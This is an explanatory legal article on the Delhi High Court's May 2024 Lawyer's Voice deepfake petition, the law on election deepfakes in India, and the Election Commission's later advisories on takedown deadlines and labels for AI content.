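# The Delhi High Court and election deepfakes: Lawyer's Voice v. Union of India (May 2024) and its aftermath

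## Deepfakes and election law in India before May 2024

*Lawyer's Voice v. Union of India* is a Delhi High Court case about political deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. An organisation called Lawyer's Voice filed it as a public interest litigation (PIL), a petition on behalf of the public in which the petitioner need not be the injured party. On 2 May 2024, during a national election, the court closed the case and referred the petitioner to the Election Commission of India (the Commission), the constitutional body that runs national and state elections.

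India voted for the Lok Sabha, the directly elected lower house of parliament, in seven phases between 19 April and 1 June 2024, with the count on 4 June. Some 968 million people could vote. When a clip surfaced in late April, some states had already voted, while others would not vote for weeks. Any court or regulator that acted during those six weeks did so while the election was under way.

Article 324 of the Constitution gives the Election Commission of India superintendence, direction and control of elections, and the courts have long treated it as a reserve of power for matters on which the statutes are silent. Under Article 329(b), an election can be challenged only by an election petition, which in practice means after the result. The Commission also has a Model Code of Conduct, which applies to parties and candidates from the announcement of an election until its completion. The Code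 forbids criticism of other parties based on unverified allegations or distortions, and it applies to what parties and candidates post online, according to the Commission's *Social Media & Fakes News* (2024), a set of training slides for election officials. As written, the Code covers many deepfakes, but it is not a statute and does not bind anonymous supporters who post them.

### The four videos

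The petition named four clips that circulated in April 2024. In one, the Bollywood actor Ranveer Singh appears to attack Prime Minister Narendra Modi and ask for votes for the Congress, the main opposition party. *Video Of Ranveer Singh Criticising PM Modi Is A Deepfake* (Das, 2024), a check for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, traced the pictures to a genuine interview with the news agency ANI. Someone had added an AI clone of Singh's voice. In the real interview, Singh praised Modi and said his purpose was to "celebrate our rich culture, heritage, history, and legacy", according to a police complaint reported by NDTV. The cloned voice says Modi wants Indians to "celebrate our painful life, fear, and unemployment", according to the petition as quoted in *'Can't Pass A Direction In Middle Of Elections, ECI Will Take Action'* (Thapliyal, 2024). Singh's father complained, and the Maharashtra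 police cyber cell registered an FIR (first information report, which opens a police investigation) against the X user accused of uploading the video.

The Aamir Khan clip worked the same way, with a cloned voice over a 2014 promotional video for the actor's television show, as Hazel Gandhi (2024) found in *Congress Functionaries Share AI Voice Clone Of Aamir Khan Targeting PM Modi*. The Chandigarh Youth Congress had posted the clip on its Facebook page on 12 April, according to the fact-checking site Newschecker. Mumbai police registered an FIR for impersonation and cheating, but against an unidentified person, Eastern Eye reported in *Aamir Khan deepfake video*.

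A flattering clip of the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi used a clone of his voice to depict him taking the oath as prime minister. *Viral Audio Clip Of Rahul Gandhi Swearing In As PM Is AI-Generated* (Chowdhury, 2024) found that Congress supporters were sharing it. NDTV reported that they had set it to music over shots of Delhi's Red Fort, with a caption promising that the day would come on 4 June. The clip seems unlikely to have deceived anyone, since the country was still voting.

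The fourth clip, which did the most damage, was an edited recording of Home Minister Amit Shah's own voice, not a deepfake. In it he appears to promise that a Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) government would end "reservation", the quotas in public jobs and education, for Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. BOOM found the original on a Telugu news channel. It was an April 2023 speech in Telangana in which Shah promised to end reservation for Muslims in that state. Alt News (2024), another fact-checker, matched the wording and reached the same conclusion. SM Hoax Slayer's *Amit Shah’s Doctored Video on Reservation Goes Viral Amid Lok Sabha Elections* (2024) shows from the timestamps that someone crudely cut eight seconds, so that the speech jumps from the word "unconstitutional" to the names of the other groups.

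This clip also drew the heaviest response. On 27 April the BJP's social media head accused the Congress's Telangana unit of sharing it and threatened legal action, according to Yadav's *Fake Video Of Amit Shah On 'Abolishing Caste-Based Reservation' Goes Viral* (2024). The OECD's database of AI incidents records that X withheld the account of Congress's Jharkhand unit and that Delhi police arrested Arun Reddy, who ran an account called Spirit of Congress (*Jharkhand Congress Account Withheld Over Amit Shah Deepfake Video*, 2024). A Delhi court later granted Reddy bail, according to the OECD's *Delhi court grants bail in Amit Shah deepfake video case* (2024).

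The OECD database and the petition both list the clip as an AI deepfake. The label matters because a rule that applies only to AI-made content would not cover the Shah video, although it misled people about a policy affecting hundreds of millions of them. Such a rule also gives people a reason to argue about how a video was made. On 16 April the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of posts about the BJP spokesman Gaurav Bhatia that he had called deepfakes or defamatory. Jain (2024), in *Deepfake Videos Can Cause Irreparable Harm*, found that one of the videos was unaltered footage of a 2019 brawl with a false caption. Jain also reports that the BJP's Amit Malviya dismissed an awkward video of one of the party's candidates as a deepfake when nobody had used AI on it. Mayank Vatsa, who works on detection at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur, told Jain that tools are better at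 spotting a deepfake than at proving that a video isn't one, so a claim like Malviya's is harder to disprove than a claim that a deepfake is real.

In April 2024, Meta widened a labelling policy that had covered only AI-made or AI-altered content, after its oversight board called the policy too narrow.

### How much AI content there was

As far as anyone measured, there were few deceptive deepfakes during the campaign. Jacob (2024), in *2024 Elections Report*, sorted the 258 election fact-checks that BOOM published in English, Hindi and Bangla between 1 March and 31 May. Twelve of them, a little under 5%, involved AI; nine were voice clones and three were deepfake videos. Another 53 involved cropped, morphed or otherwise doctored material, a group in which Jacob includes the Shah video. The biggest group, 111 or 43%, was old or unrelated footage passed off as new. These are shares of what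 one newsroom chose to check, so they don't measure what voters saw.

Other counts were also low. Vatsa's department had expected to process 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes over three months and received 800 to 1,000. Vatsa attributed some of the shortfall to language, because most deepfake research concerns English and a good fake in Hindi or a regional language takes money and a dedicated team. Kiran Garimella, a Rutgers University researcher who studies WhatsApp in India, told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen was AI-generated. Context's article, *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* (2024), gives no sample size. More precise figures are available for the months before the campaign. About 400 WhatsApp users in three villages in central and northern India shared data from their groups. Among more than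 2,000 items that the app had marked "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023, annotators found fewer than a dozen made with generative AI. Three villages cannot represent all of India, and the tools improved between that autumn and April 2024.

The counts may be low because the most common kind of AI fake was also the hardest to detect. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, a fact-checkers' project with a public WhatsApp tipline, reviewed hundreds of audio and video files from March 2024 onwards. *Year of elections* (Raina 2024), by the unit's head, reports that synthetic voice tracks on otherwise ordinary video were more common than deepfakes, and that detection tools struggle with cloned speech mixed with music or background noise. None of these figures measures whether a fake changed a vote.

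Most of the AI content in campaigns was made openly, or at least with permission. Parties spent an estimated $50 million on authorised AI content, according to the magazine New Lines. Much of the paid work was outreach, in which firms used a politician's face and voice to make personalised messages for party workers. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs one such firm, says in Index on Censorship's *How artificial intelligence is influencing elections in India* (2024) that clients also asked for fake audio of rivals blundering through speeches and for opponents' faces on explicit images. Some wanted deliberately bad fakes of their own candidate so that they could dismiss any damaging real footage as fake too. Jadoun says his firm refused all of these requests, but he doubts that every firm did.

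*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful way to sort this material. It classifies clips by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden, and by whether the clip promotes or disparages its subject. The study draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, 37 of them in India just after the vote, including consultants and influencers who made the content. Indian creators mostly avoided hidden, derogatory clips, the classic deepfake threat, citing fear of legal trouble and damage to their reputations. Interviews can't establish how common each kind of clip was, and people who make political content for a living have reason to describe themselves as careful. If their account is right, though, existing law deterred professionals to some degree, even where enforcement was slow.

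Consent does not settle cases in which a promotional deepfake depicts someone who has died. Tech Policy Press reported that in February the official X account of the AIADMK, a Tamil Nadu party, posted AI audio of its late leader J. Jayalalithaa backing her successor, and that a video recreated M. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister of the state who died in 2018.

### What the law reached

No Indian election statute mentioned deepfakes in 2024. The existing provisions were older, and each covered different conduct and operated on a different timeline.

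Section 123(4) of the Representation of the People Act 1951 makes it a "corrupt practice" to publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, if the publisher does not believe it to be true and it is likely to harm the candidate's chances. It applies to candidates, their agents, and others who act with their consent. A High Court can void the winner's election, but only through an election petition after the result, when the clip has already had its effect on voters. On a plain reading, the provision also covers none of the four videos. Singh and Khan were not candidates, and a fake celebrity endorsement contains no false statement about a rival's character. The Gandhi clip praises its subject, and the Shah clip misstates a party's policy.

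Criminal law applied to everyone, whether or not they belonged to a party. The Indian Penal Code, which remained in force until July 2024, punished cheating by impersonation (section 419), cheating (section 420) and forgery meant to harm a reputation (section 469), and its definition of forgery covered false electronic records. The Information Technology Act added an offence of cheating by impersonation using a computer. Police could open a case within days, as they did for both actors, though a trial usually takes years. An FIR does not itself remove a video, and it needs a suspect whom police can find. Enforcement also depends on which police force pursues the case. The Delhi police, who arrested Reddy, report to the home ministry, which Shah headed.

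The IT Rules, the 2021 rules under the Information Technology Act that set the duties of online platforms, worked faster. Platforms had 24 hours to act on a complaint of impersonation, including by "artificially morphed images", and 36 hours to obey a court order or government notice. A platform that failed risked its legal immunity for what users post. The government had reminded companies of the 36-hour limit after a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna went viral in 2023, FairPlanet reported. (The government shortened the deadlines in 2026.)

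The 24-hour duty was weak because only the person depicted, or someone acting for them, could trigger it, not a voter or fact-checker who spotted a fake. The rules also did not clearly require a platform that removed one post to look for copies. The Shah clip again fits badly, since nobody in it impersonates anybody. A takedown on X or Facebook also does little about WhatsApp, where Garimella found that 40% of the viral content was material that fact-checkers had already dealt with.

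The IT ministry issued an advisory on 1 March 2024 and a revised one on 15 March, asking platforms to label synthetic content and remove unlawful deepfakes. Neither advisory had statutory force, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

### Which online material needed approval in advance

The Election Commission of India had one tool that applied before publication, pre-certification, which requires a Commission committee to approve political advertisements. The requirement dates from a 2004 Supreme Court order on television and cable advertising, which the Commission's *Handbook on Media Matters for CEOs & DEOs* (2024) treats as the founding authority for the committees. The Commission extended the requirement to social media and websites by an instruction of 25 October 2013.

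According to the Election Commission of India's *Media, MCMC and Paid News* (2024), another set of training slides, advertisements on social media and internet sites need certification whether or not an election is under way. Messages, comments, photos and videos that someone uploads to their own account do not count as political advertisements, even if the uploader is a party or candidate. So a party needed a certificate to buy space on Facebook for a video, but could post the same video on its own page without one. The slides do not cover cases where a party pays to boost a post already on its page.

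All four clips reached the public as ordinary posts. Pre-certification would have caught none of them.

Certification was also not designed to check whether advertisements were true. Parties and candidates had to apply at least three days before an advertisement ran, and other organisations at least seven. The committee decided within two days. Its criteria covered obscenity, defamation, incitement, attacks on religions, criticism of anyone by name and the principles of the Model Code, but not whether a face or voice was real. The certificate carried a disclaimer leaving responsibility for factual accuracy "wholly with the publisher/advertiser".

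For everything else, the Commission relied on reports of violations. District committees monitored social media and reported violations to the state election office, which passed them to the Commission's officers, who asked the platform to act. In March 2019, platforms had adopted a Voluntary Code of Ethics that included a priority channel for such requests. The process had many steps for a clip that can go viral in an afternoon, and it depended on the platforms' voluntary cooperation.

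### Warnings to the Commission

In March 2024, before voting began, three digital rights groups, Access Now, the Internet Freedom Foundation and the Software Freedom Law Center, India, wrote to the Chief Election Commissioner about the gap, together with 26 individuals. Their letter, SFLC.in's *Urgent need for intervention on generative AI and manipulated media content* (2024), argues that Article 324 already gave the Commission the power to act. It asks that platforms identify the risks their services pose to elections, set up internal election task forces, and take proportionate measures against manipulated media, such as clear labels on AI content. It asks nothing of the political parties, although party accounts shared several of the fakes that April.

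On 24 April, five days after the first phase of voting, Lawyer's Voice sent the Commission a representation (a formal written request that a public authority use its powers) complaining of the "unchecked and unregulated" use of deepfake videos in the campaign. Eight days later, its petition was before the High Court.

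## The petition and the hearing of 2 May 2024

On Wednesday 1 May, a week after Lawyer's Voice sent the Commission its representation, the organisation's senior advocate, Jayant Mehta, asked a two-judge bench of the Delhi High Court for an urgent hearing. Acting Chief Justice Manmohan and Justice Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora asked whether the organisation had tried the platforms' grievance officers. Mehta said his clients had done whatever they could. According to ETV Bharat's *Plea in Delhi HC against Circulation of Deepfake Videos during LS Polls* (2024), he said platforms took 24 to 48 hours to respond and the damage was done by then. The judges agreed to hear the case the next day if the papers were ready by 12:30 that afternoon, the legal news site LawChakra reported.

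The reported title is *Lawyer's Voice v. Union of India & Ors.* The respondents included the central government and the Commission, so the body that had received the representation was now also a party whom the court could order to act. Lawyer's Voice wanted three orders, which Thapliyal and DT Next's *Delhi HC directs EC to decide representation on use of deepfake tech* set out between them:

- The Commission would write guidelines for verifying video messages so as to weed out deepfakes, or else prohibit deepfake technology in any medium used to reach voters. Either measure would last until the results.
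- The Commission would compile data on deepfakes of candidates and political leaders since 1 January and file a report with the court.
- Google, Meta and X would take down and block deepfakes of candidates, political leaders and other public figures until the results on 4 June.

These three orders differ widely in scope. A ban on the technology in any medium would have stopped the authorised voice clones on which parties were spending millions, and probably much satire, while the data report would have restricted nobody. Read strictly, none of the orders would have covered the edited recording of Amit Shah.

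The petition relied on politicians' rights to privacy and to control the use of their persona, and on the public's right to know correct facts. Lawyer's Voice argued that third parties could use deepfakes to swing an election by misleading voters, and that voters who could not tell a politician's real words from false ones would be unable to hold that politician to account. It also cited a voluntary code in which European political parties had promised not to use deepfakes in the European Parliament elections of June 2024, but a pledge by parties is weak support for a court order against platforms.

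Lawyer's Voice conceded that controlling access to the technology might be impossible. It wanted a "swift and effective" framework put in place quickly, because five of the seven phases of voting, in more than 300 constituencies, were still to come.

### The arguments in court

The account of the 2 May hearing is based on press reports, mainly Thapliyal's for the legal news site LiveLaw and an agency story that NDTV published.

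Mehta's main complaint was about time. He accepted that a regulatory framework existed but said it had a huge gap, because the law allowed 24 hours for action against a video. Thapliyal quotes him as calling that period "too less", while NDTV quotes him as saying "too long", which fits his argument. The Walkers' *Delhi High Court Directs Election Commission to Address Deepfake Video Concerns* (2024) reports that he also presented European research on people who still believe a video, or remain distressed by it, after it has been exposed as fake. If the research is right, even a fast takedown does little for people who have already watched the video, which is a better argument for checking videos before publication than for a shorter deadline.

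The judges answered that people had always spread rumours about politicians at election time and that only the methodology had changed. Mehta said deepfakes were a lot more vicious and faster. Fact-checkers' counts published later support the judges on one point, since AI figured in under 5% of BOOM's election fact-checks and old or unrelated footage was far more common. But the comparison with rumours doesn't address the complaint about speed, or the fact that a rumour doesn't usually reach voters in the politician's own voice.

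Mehta next wanted the Commission to instruct platforms to prevent replication, because users upload a video again after a platform removes it. The bench replied that no technology could stop people from uploading deepfakes. It said that anyone could make one, and that once the platform knew the handle and disabled the account, "that's max that can be done".

That answer conflates two problems. Nobody can prevent the first upload of a new fake. Finding further copies of a known video is much easier, and platforms already did it for child abuse images and copyrighted films by comparing digital fingerprints, although a determined user can sometimes evade the match by altering the file. The bench seems to have partly accepted this distinction, because it went on to suggest that the Commission could pass a "dynamic order" disabling every link through which users had reposted a deepfake. Such an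 order also covers copies that turn up later, so the complainant needn't begin again with each one. Manmohan had written the 2019 judgment that introduced dynamic injunctions to India, in a case against websites that pirated films.

Mehta's most ambitious proposal was pre-certification. He said the Commission already certified political advertisements for print and electronic media and should do something similar for social media. The judges thought this unworkable. Politicians meet people in the street and give impromptu speeches during a campaign, and the judges compared the proposal to making politicians seek the Commission's approval before every rally, NDTV reported.

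The strength of that reply depends on what Mehta was asking for. If he wanted pre-certification for everything on social media, hundreds of millions of people would have needed official approval to post, and the bench was right to refuse. The Walkers reports a narrower request, that the Commission review videos posted by political parties. A party can't submit an impromptu speech in advance, but it has time to submit a video it has edited. Even so, the narrower scheme would have missed clips posted by anonymous supporters, and it would have needed a new test for whether a face or voice was real. Paid advertisements on social media already needed certificates and ordinary posts did not, but the press accounts don't mention either side telling the judges this.

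Counsel for the Commission, Ankit Agarwal, said that all four videos were down, that the police had registered FIRs and that X had withheld the accounts. The judges therefore had no example that was still online, and they had some reason to believe that the existing system worked, at least for clips well known enough to be included in a petition. Agarwal also offered the bench a way to avoid deciding the matter itself. He said that if Lawyer's Voice filed a comprehensive representation, the Commission would decide it by 6 May and take any necessary steps.

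The bench deferred to the Election Commission of India (ECI). "We have to trust the ECI," Manmohan said, and the judges repeated the point several times. They said the Commission was a constitutional body and was "not remediless". They answered the demand for new rules by saying that such matters should be dealt with before an election: "At the 11th hour, courts cannot interfere."

### What the court ordered

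The Walkers quotes what appear to be the operative sentences of the written order, in which the court permitted Lawyer's Voice to file a comprehensive representation that day and directed the Commission to decide it "in accordance with law" by 6 May. The court then closed the petition. The Walkers calls this a dismissal, but the other reports say the petition was "disposed of", meaning that the court ended the case without rejecting the claims on their merits.

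Much of what made the news was the judges' oral remarks. Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court "trusts ECI to act" on deepfake videos* reports their oral remark that the authorities must act against accounts that repeatedly post fake videos and should make their names public. The dynamic order was also a suggestion, and neither remark bound the Commission or the platforms.

Lawyer's Voice had already written to the Commission on 24 April. The court told it to write again and gave the Commission four days to answer, as the Commission's own counsel had offered. The deadline was useful because the third phase of voting was on 7 May. But the direction to decide "in accordance with law" left the content of the decision entirely to the Commission, and by closing the case the judges gave up the chance to see what it decided.

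### Article 329(b) and petitions during an election

The bench's reluctance has a long history. Under Article 329(b), nobody may call a parliamentary or state election "in question except by an election petition". High Courts have a wide power under Article 226 to order public authorities to act or refrain from acting, but Article 329 opens with the words "notwithstanding anything in this Constitution", so it overrides that power wherever it applies. The courts have had to decide how far it applies before the result is declared.

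The Supreme Court first addressed this question in *N.P. Ponnuswami v. Returning Officer* (1952). An official had rejected Ponnuswami's nomination paper, and he asked the High Court to intervene before the vote. He argued that "election" meant only the final result, so a challenge to an earlier step did not question an election. The court instead read "election" as the entire procedure for returning a candidate to the legislature. It held that the law did not provide for two challenges to the same proceedings, one during the election and one after it, because a High Court and an election tribunal might reach opposite conclusions. The court also attached great importance to finishing elections on schedule. A candidate with a grievance therefore had to wait until the election was over and file an election petition.

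The Supreme Court took the same view in *Mohinder Singh Gill v. Chief Election Commissioner* (1978). A mob had destroyed ballot papers during the count in a Punjab constituency in 1977, and the Commission cancelled the poll and ordered a new one. Gill, who said he had been winning, went to court. The Supreme Court treated the new poll as a step in the election and held that he had to wait until the election was over. But it distinguished challenges that interfere with an election's progress from decisions that help to complete it. It also upheld the Commission's reserve power under Article 324, which is the legal basis for the Delhi bench's view that the Commission was "not remediless".

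The Supreme Court developed that distinction in *Election Commission of India v. Ashok Kumar* (2000), after the Kerala High Court had intervened over the counting of votes in the 1999 general election. The Supreme Court disapproved of the intervention but set out what courts may do during an election. They must postpone any challenge that would interrupt, obstruct or delay the election proceedings. They may act to smooth the progress of the election, remove obstacles, or preserve evidence that would otherwise be lost before the result. They may also review a decision of the Commission that is arbitrary, made in bad faith or in breach of the law. The court told judges to use these powers with great caution.

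None of the press reports of 2 May mentions Article 329(b) or any of these cases. The judges spoke of timing and trust, and said that intervention would not be "proper". This wording suggests that they chose not to intervene rather than finding that they had no power to do so.

The judges did not apply Article 329(b), but the petition looks permissible under the test in *Ashok Kumar*. Lawyer's Voice wanted the Commission to do more. It was not challenging a result, a nomination or a date, and none of its three requests would have delayed a vote. However, a passage in *Ponnuswami* is broad enough to bar the petition if read literally. The court says there that the opening words of the article exclude the High Court from "any matter which may arise while the elections are in progress", which would include deepfakes.

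The reasoning in *Ponnuswami* also assumes that the complainant can seek a remedy after the election. A candidate whose nomination was wrongly rejected can file an election petition and have the result set aside. But the fake Ranveer Singh clip does not fit the corrupt practice of publishing false statements about a candidate's character, so telling a voter deceived by it to wait until after the election denies that voter any remedy.

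The Supreme Court has since taken a stricter tone. In *Meenakshi Natarajan v. Election Commission of India* (2026), a Congress candidate for the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, challenged the rejection of her nomination. Her counsel cited *Gill* and *Ashok Kumar* to argue that she wanted to help the election run properly, not obstruct it. The court dismissed her petition on 12 June 2026. It refused to make an exception for glaring errors because Article 329 contains none, and it wrote that courts had rejected every attempt to "interject" during an election. A judge could quote that sentence today to turn away a deepfake petition. But the case concerned a rejected nomination, as *Ponnuswami* did, and a petition about campaign content raises a different question.

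### What the Supreme Court did in 2004

There is also a precedent on the other side, which Mehta's argument depended on even if he didn't name it. On the eve of a general election, the Supreme Court created the pre-certification system that he wanted to extend.

The dispute began with a rule that banned political advertisements on cable television. In March 2004 the Andhra Pradesh High Court suspended the rule, and the information ministry appealed. On 2 April the Supreme Court asked the Election Commission to propose "modalities" for regulating such advertisements during the coming election, and the Commission suggested a detailed procedure in an affidavit, according to a summary of *Secretary, Ministry of Information and Broadcasting v. Gemini TV (P) Ltd* (2004). The court made its order on 13 April, which was a week before voting started, according to ThePrint's *This 2004 SC order is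 behind Election Commission decision*.

The Delhi High Court later reproduced much of the Supreme Court's order in *Dhrone Diwan & Ors v. Election Commission of India & Ors* (2025), where it again left it to the Commission to deal with campaign material during an election. Since the Commission could not vet every advertisement itself, the Supreme Court authorised it to delegate the work to district officials. Each state's chief electoral officer could appoint a committee to hear complaints about the officials' decisions. Parties and candidates had 24 hours to make any changes the officials required, and a decision could be challenged only in the Supreme Court. The order was in force from 16 April to 10 May, the last day of polling.

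It began as a stopgap and became a permanent institution. Fifteen years later the Commission relied on it to stop NaMo TV, a channel promoting Narendra Modi, from showing uncertified content.

*Gemini TV* suggests that Indian courts will sometimes make rules for an election at the last moment. The 2004 election had already begun, as *Ponnuswami* defined "election", with the first nominations filed in March. But the case is a weaker precedent for Lawyer's Voice than it looks. The Supreme Court was filling a gap that another court had just created. It was dealing with a limited number of broadcasters, who could refuse an advertisement that had no certificate. Article 142 also lets it make any order needed for "complete justice", a power High Courts do not have. And it took eleven days, during which the Commission designed the certification system, whereas the Delhi bench heard the petition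 the day after it was filed, when two phases of voting were already over.

### Whether the bench should have done more

The judges had good reason to hold back on the main requests. Lawyer's Voice relied on four clips to seek a ban or a verification scheme covering every medium in India. It also wanted the court to order Google, Meta and X to block content, but the press reports name no lawyer for those companies. Nobody had settled what counted as a deepfake, or whether the ban would cover parody or clones of politicians' voices made with their consent. A badly drafted order would have led to the removal of lawful political speech in the weeks when it mattered most, with little time to correct mistakes. The Commission had staff in every district and a channel to the platforms, and it promised an answer within four days.

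The "11th hour" argument is weaker. The Tribune quotes the bench as saying that these matters "should be resolved prior to elections". SFLC.in and its co-signatories had tried to do that by writing to the Commission in March, after an expert discussion on 7 March about deepfakes and the coming vote. If the Commission could have acted then and didn't, its delay is an odd reason for leaving the matter with it. Lawyer's Voice was late too, since it sent its representation only after the first phase of voting. But a petition filed in February could not have included any of the four clips, and a court might well have called the danger speculative. Campaign deepfakes mostly appear during campaigns, so a court that won't consider them then will seldom find a suitable time to do so.

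The judges also had options well short of writing a code. They could have ordered the data report, which would not have restricted anyone's speech and which probably nobody compiled without an order. The press accounts record no answer to that request. They could have put their own suggestion about reposted copies into the order, at least as something the Commission had to consider. Or they could have kept the petition open for another week and asked the Commission to return with its decision, much as the Supreme Court had asked it for a plan in 2004. None of these steps would have delayed the voting. The court was right to refuse the ban, but its decision to close the case before the Commission had answered is much harder to defend.

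On 6 May, the deadline the court had set, the Commission told parties to remove fake content within three hours of noticing it, in *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024). On 8 May the bench asked the central government to respond to a wider petition against the non-regulation of deepfakes, as Thapliyal (2024) reported in *Journalist Rajat Sharma Moves Delhi High Court Against Non-Regulation Of Deepfake Technology*.

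## The Election Commission's advisories, May 2024 to October 2025

On 6 May 2024, the day before the third phase of voting, the Commission wrote to the heads of all recognised national and state parties about their use of social media. The letter was an advisory, not a statute or statutory rule. TaxGuru (2024) reproduces the full text, which begins with existing law on impersonation, forgery and false statements about candidates, then gives nine directions.

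Parties may not use social media to spread information that is "patently false, untrue or misleading", or to impersonate anyone. The ban covers synthetic content that reasonably appears authentic and "dishonestly or fraudulently" deceives the recipient. Parties must also keep deepfakes that break existing rules off their official accounts. Three of the directions are unrelated to AI and concern content that demeans women, the use of children in campaigns, and violence to animals. The Commission did not ban AI tools, as BOOM's *ECI Cracks Down On Deepfakes, Sets 3-Hour Deadline For Fake Content Removal* pointed out, so parties could still use authorised clones of their own leaders' voices.

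When a party learns of a deepfake, it must take the post down immediately, and within three hours at most. It must also identify and warn the person in the party who was responsible. Parties must report unlawful content, and fake accounts that imitate their official ones, to the platform. If the material stays up, they are to approach the Grievance Appellate Committee, a government-appointed panel under the IT Rules that hears appeals against platforms' handling of complaints. Under the rules, the committee should try to decide within 30 days. The target date for an appeal filed on 6 May was therefore 5 June, the day after votes were counted.

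The three hours start when a party is notified, so a deepfake posted at nine in the morning can stay up until midnight if notice comes at nine at night. The Commission did not specify who can give notice or how to prove when a party received it. Some parties were sharing deepfakes from their official accounts, so it was unclear what "notice" could mean for a party's own posts. Firstpost's *EC cracks whip on deepfakes amid Lok Sabha polls* (2024) relays that criticism from the Indian Express.

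The letter applies the three-hour limit to "deepfake audios/videos", but the Election Commission of India's press note of the same day applies it to all the prohibited content, including ordinary misinformation. Under the letter's wording, a party that posted the edited recording of Amit Shah would have broken the ban on misleading information but might not have had to remove the clip within three hours.

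### What the letter left out

The only consequence the Commission's letter adds for deepfakes is the party's warning to its own worker. The letter contains no threat of sanctions by the Commission itself, though the Commission did use them that spring. It barred the president of the BRS, a Telangana party, from campaigning for 48 hours over statements at a press meeting. Police treated ordinary users much more harshly. According to Firstpost, police arrested a man on 2 May for sharing a fake video of the Uttar Pradesh chief minister in a post that had received 11 likes, and accused him of offences that carry up to seven years in prison.

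The letter also bound only parties, which can delete their own posts but can only complain about posts by anonymous supporters. It gave the platforms no instructions and did not mention WhatsApp, which has more than 500 million users in India.

The Commission could ask platforms directly to remove posts, but seems to have done so sparingly. In reply to a freedom-of-information request, it said it had sent Facebook 21 takedown orders between January 2023 and 19 April 2024, two of them during the general election (Samariya, 2025, *Ashlesh Biradar vs Election Commission Of India*). When asked which law allowed it to issue such orders, the Commission cited the platforms' Voluntary Code of Ethics.

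Lawyer's Voice got none of its requests in full. The table includes the two proposals that its counsel added in court.

| Request | The Commission's response on 6 May | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for verifying videos, or a ban on deepfakes in any medium | Barred parties from posting deceptive deepfakes; created no way to verify videos | Partly met |
| Data on deepfakes since 1 January | None | Ignored |
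| Takedown and blocking by Google, Meta and X | Told parties to remove their own posts and report other content; ordered nothing from platforms | Partly met |
| Action faster than the existing 24 hours | Three hours from notice, for parties only | Partly met |
| Pre-certification of social media videos | None | Ignored |

### Whether the court prompted the letter

In its press note, the Commission attributed the directions to parties' violations of the Model Code and did not mention the court. In the letter, however, it wrote that it was "taking cognizance of the directions of the Hon'ble Delhi High Court" and gave the number of the Lawyer's Voice petition. It issued the letter on the last day the court had allowed. Later press reports, such as The New Indian's *ECI issues an advisory to all national and state-recognized political parties* (2025), also trace the guidelines to the court's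 directions.

The Commission also faced pressure from outside the court. About a week before the letter, and before the hearing, a BJP delegation led by the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had asked it for "urgent measures" on deepfakes, BOOM reported. Digital rights groups had been asking since March. The directions on women, children and animals address nothing raised in the petition, so the Commission may have added deepfakes to a broader reminder about social media. The court's order probably determined when the letter went out. It is harder to know whether the Commission would have sent a similar letter without the order, but the request from the ruling party's IT minister makes that quite likely.

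The court had told the Commission to decide a representation, and the letter was an odd way to do that. The Commission addressed it to political parties, did not name Lawyer's Voice, and gave no reasons for leaving out the data report or pre-certification. It does not appear to have published a separate decision. If the letter was the decision, Lawyer's Voice received no reasons to challenge.

### The labelling rules of 2025

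The May 2024 letter dealt with deception, while the Commission's advisory of 16 January 2025, issued shortly before the Delhi state election of 5 February, covered AI content that parties used openly. It advised parties, candidates and star campaigners to label images, video and audio that they had made or significantly altered with AI, using terms such as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content". Campaign advertisements with synthetic content also needed a disclaimer. The labels had to be "prominent and easily discernible", but Storyboard18's *Election Commission's advisory to political parties* (2025) gives no minimum size or duration.

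The advisory came days after Delhi police registered a case against the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP), which then governed Delhi (Joy 2025, Deccan Herald). The case concerned AI videos of Narendra Modi and Amit Shah that the party had posted on 10 and 13 January, according to Scroll. The Free Press Journal's *'Maintain Transparency And Accountability'* (2025) mentions five first information reports (FIRs) in the days before the advisory.

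On 24 October 2025, two weeks before the Bihar state election, the Commission replaced its general advice on labels with specific requirements. A label must cover at least 10% of the visible area of an image, or the first 10% of an audio clip. On video, it must run along the top of the screen. Parties must use the caption or metadata to name whoever generated the content. They must also keep internal records of their AI material, including the creator's details and timestamps, for the Commission to inspect. Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025) sets out these terms.

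The October advisory also prohibits content that misrepresents a person's identity, appearance or voice without consent in a way that could mislead voters. Parties again have three hours to remove offending posts from their official accounts, but the advisory now makes clear that a report from someone else starts that period. The advisory took effect at once and applies until further orders, so the Commission needn't reissue it for each election. News On AIR's *Election Commission urges responsible use of social media during ongoing elections* (2026) shows the Commission still repeating the labelling rule.

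The Commission invoked its powers under Article 324 this time, and Storyboard18 calls the directions binding. But the press reports again mention no specific penalty for a party that ignores them. The option of naming the creator only in metadata is also weak, because ordinary voters don't look at metadata and many apps strip it when someone shares a file.

### A 60-second voice message under each advisory

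Suppose a party uses a clone of its leader's voice, with the leader's consent, to make a 60-second audio message. Under the May 2024 letter, the party could post it without a label as long as it didn't dishonestly deceive anyone. From January 2025 the party was supposed to label it. The label would have to be spoken, but the Commission had not said where in the recording it belonged, so the party could have put the words "AI-generated" at the end, after many listeners had stopped listening. Under the October 2025 advisory, the label must occupy the first six seconds, and the party must also name the message's creator and keep a record of its production.

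The May 2024 letter barred the party from using the message to deceive voters if it cloned a rival's voice without consent. The January 2025 advisory added a labelling requirement and left that ban in place. The October 2025 advisory is less clear about parody, because it prohibits an unauthorised clone only if the clone can mislead voters, and a listener who has just heard a six-second disclaimer may not be misled. But anyone who forwards the message can cut the disclaimer, and none of the three advisories binds a supporter with no role in the campaign.

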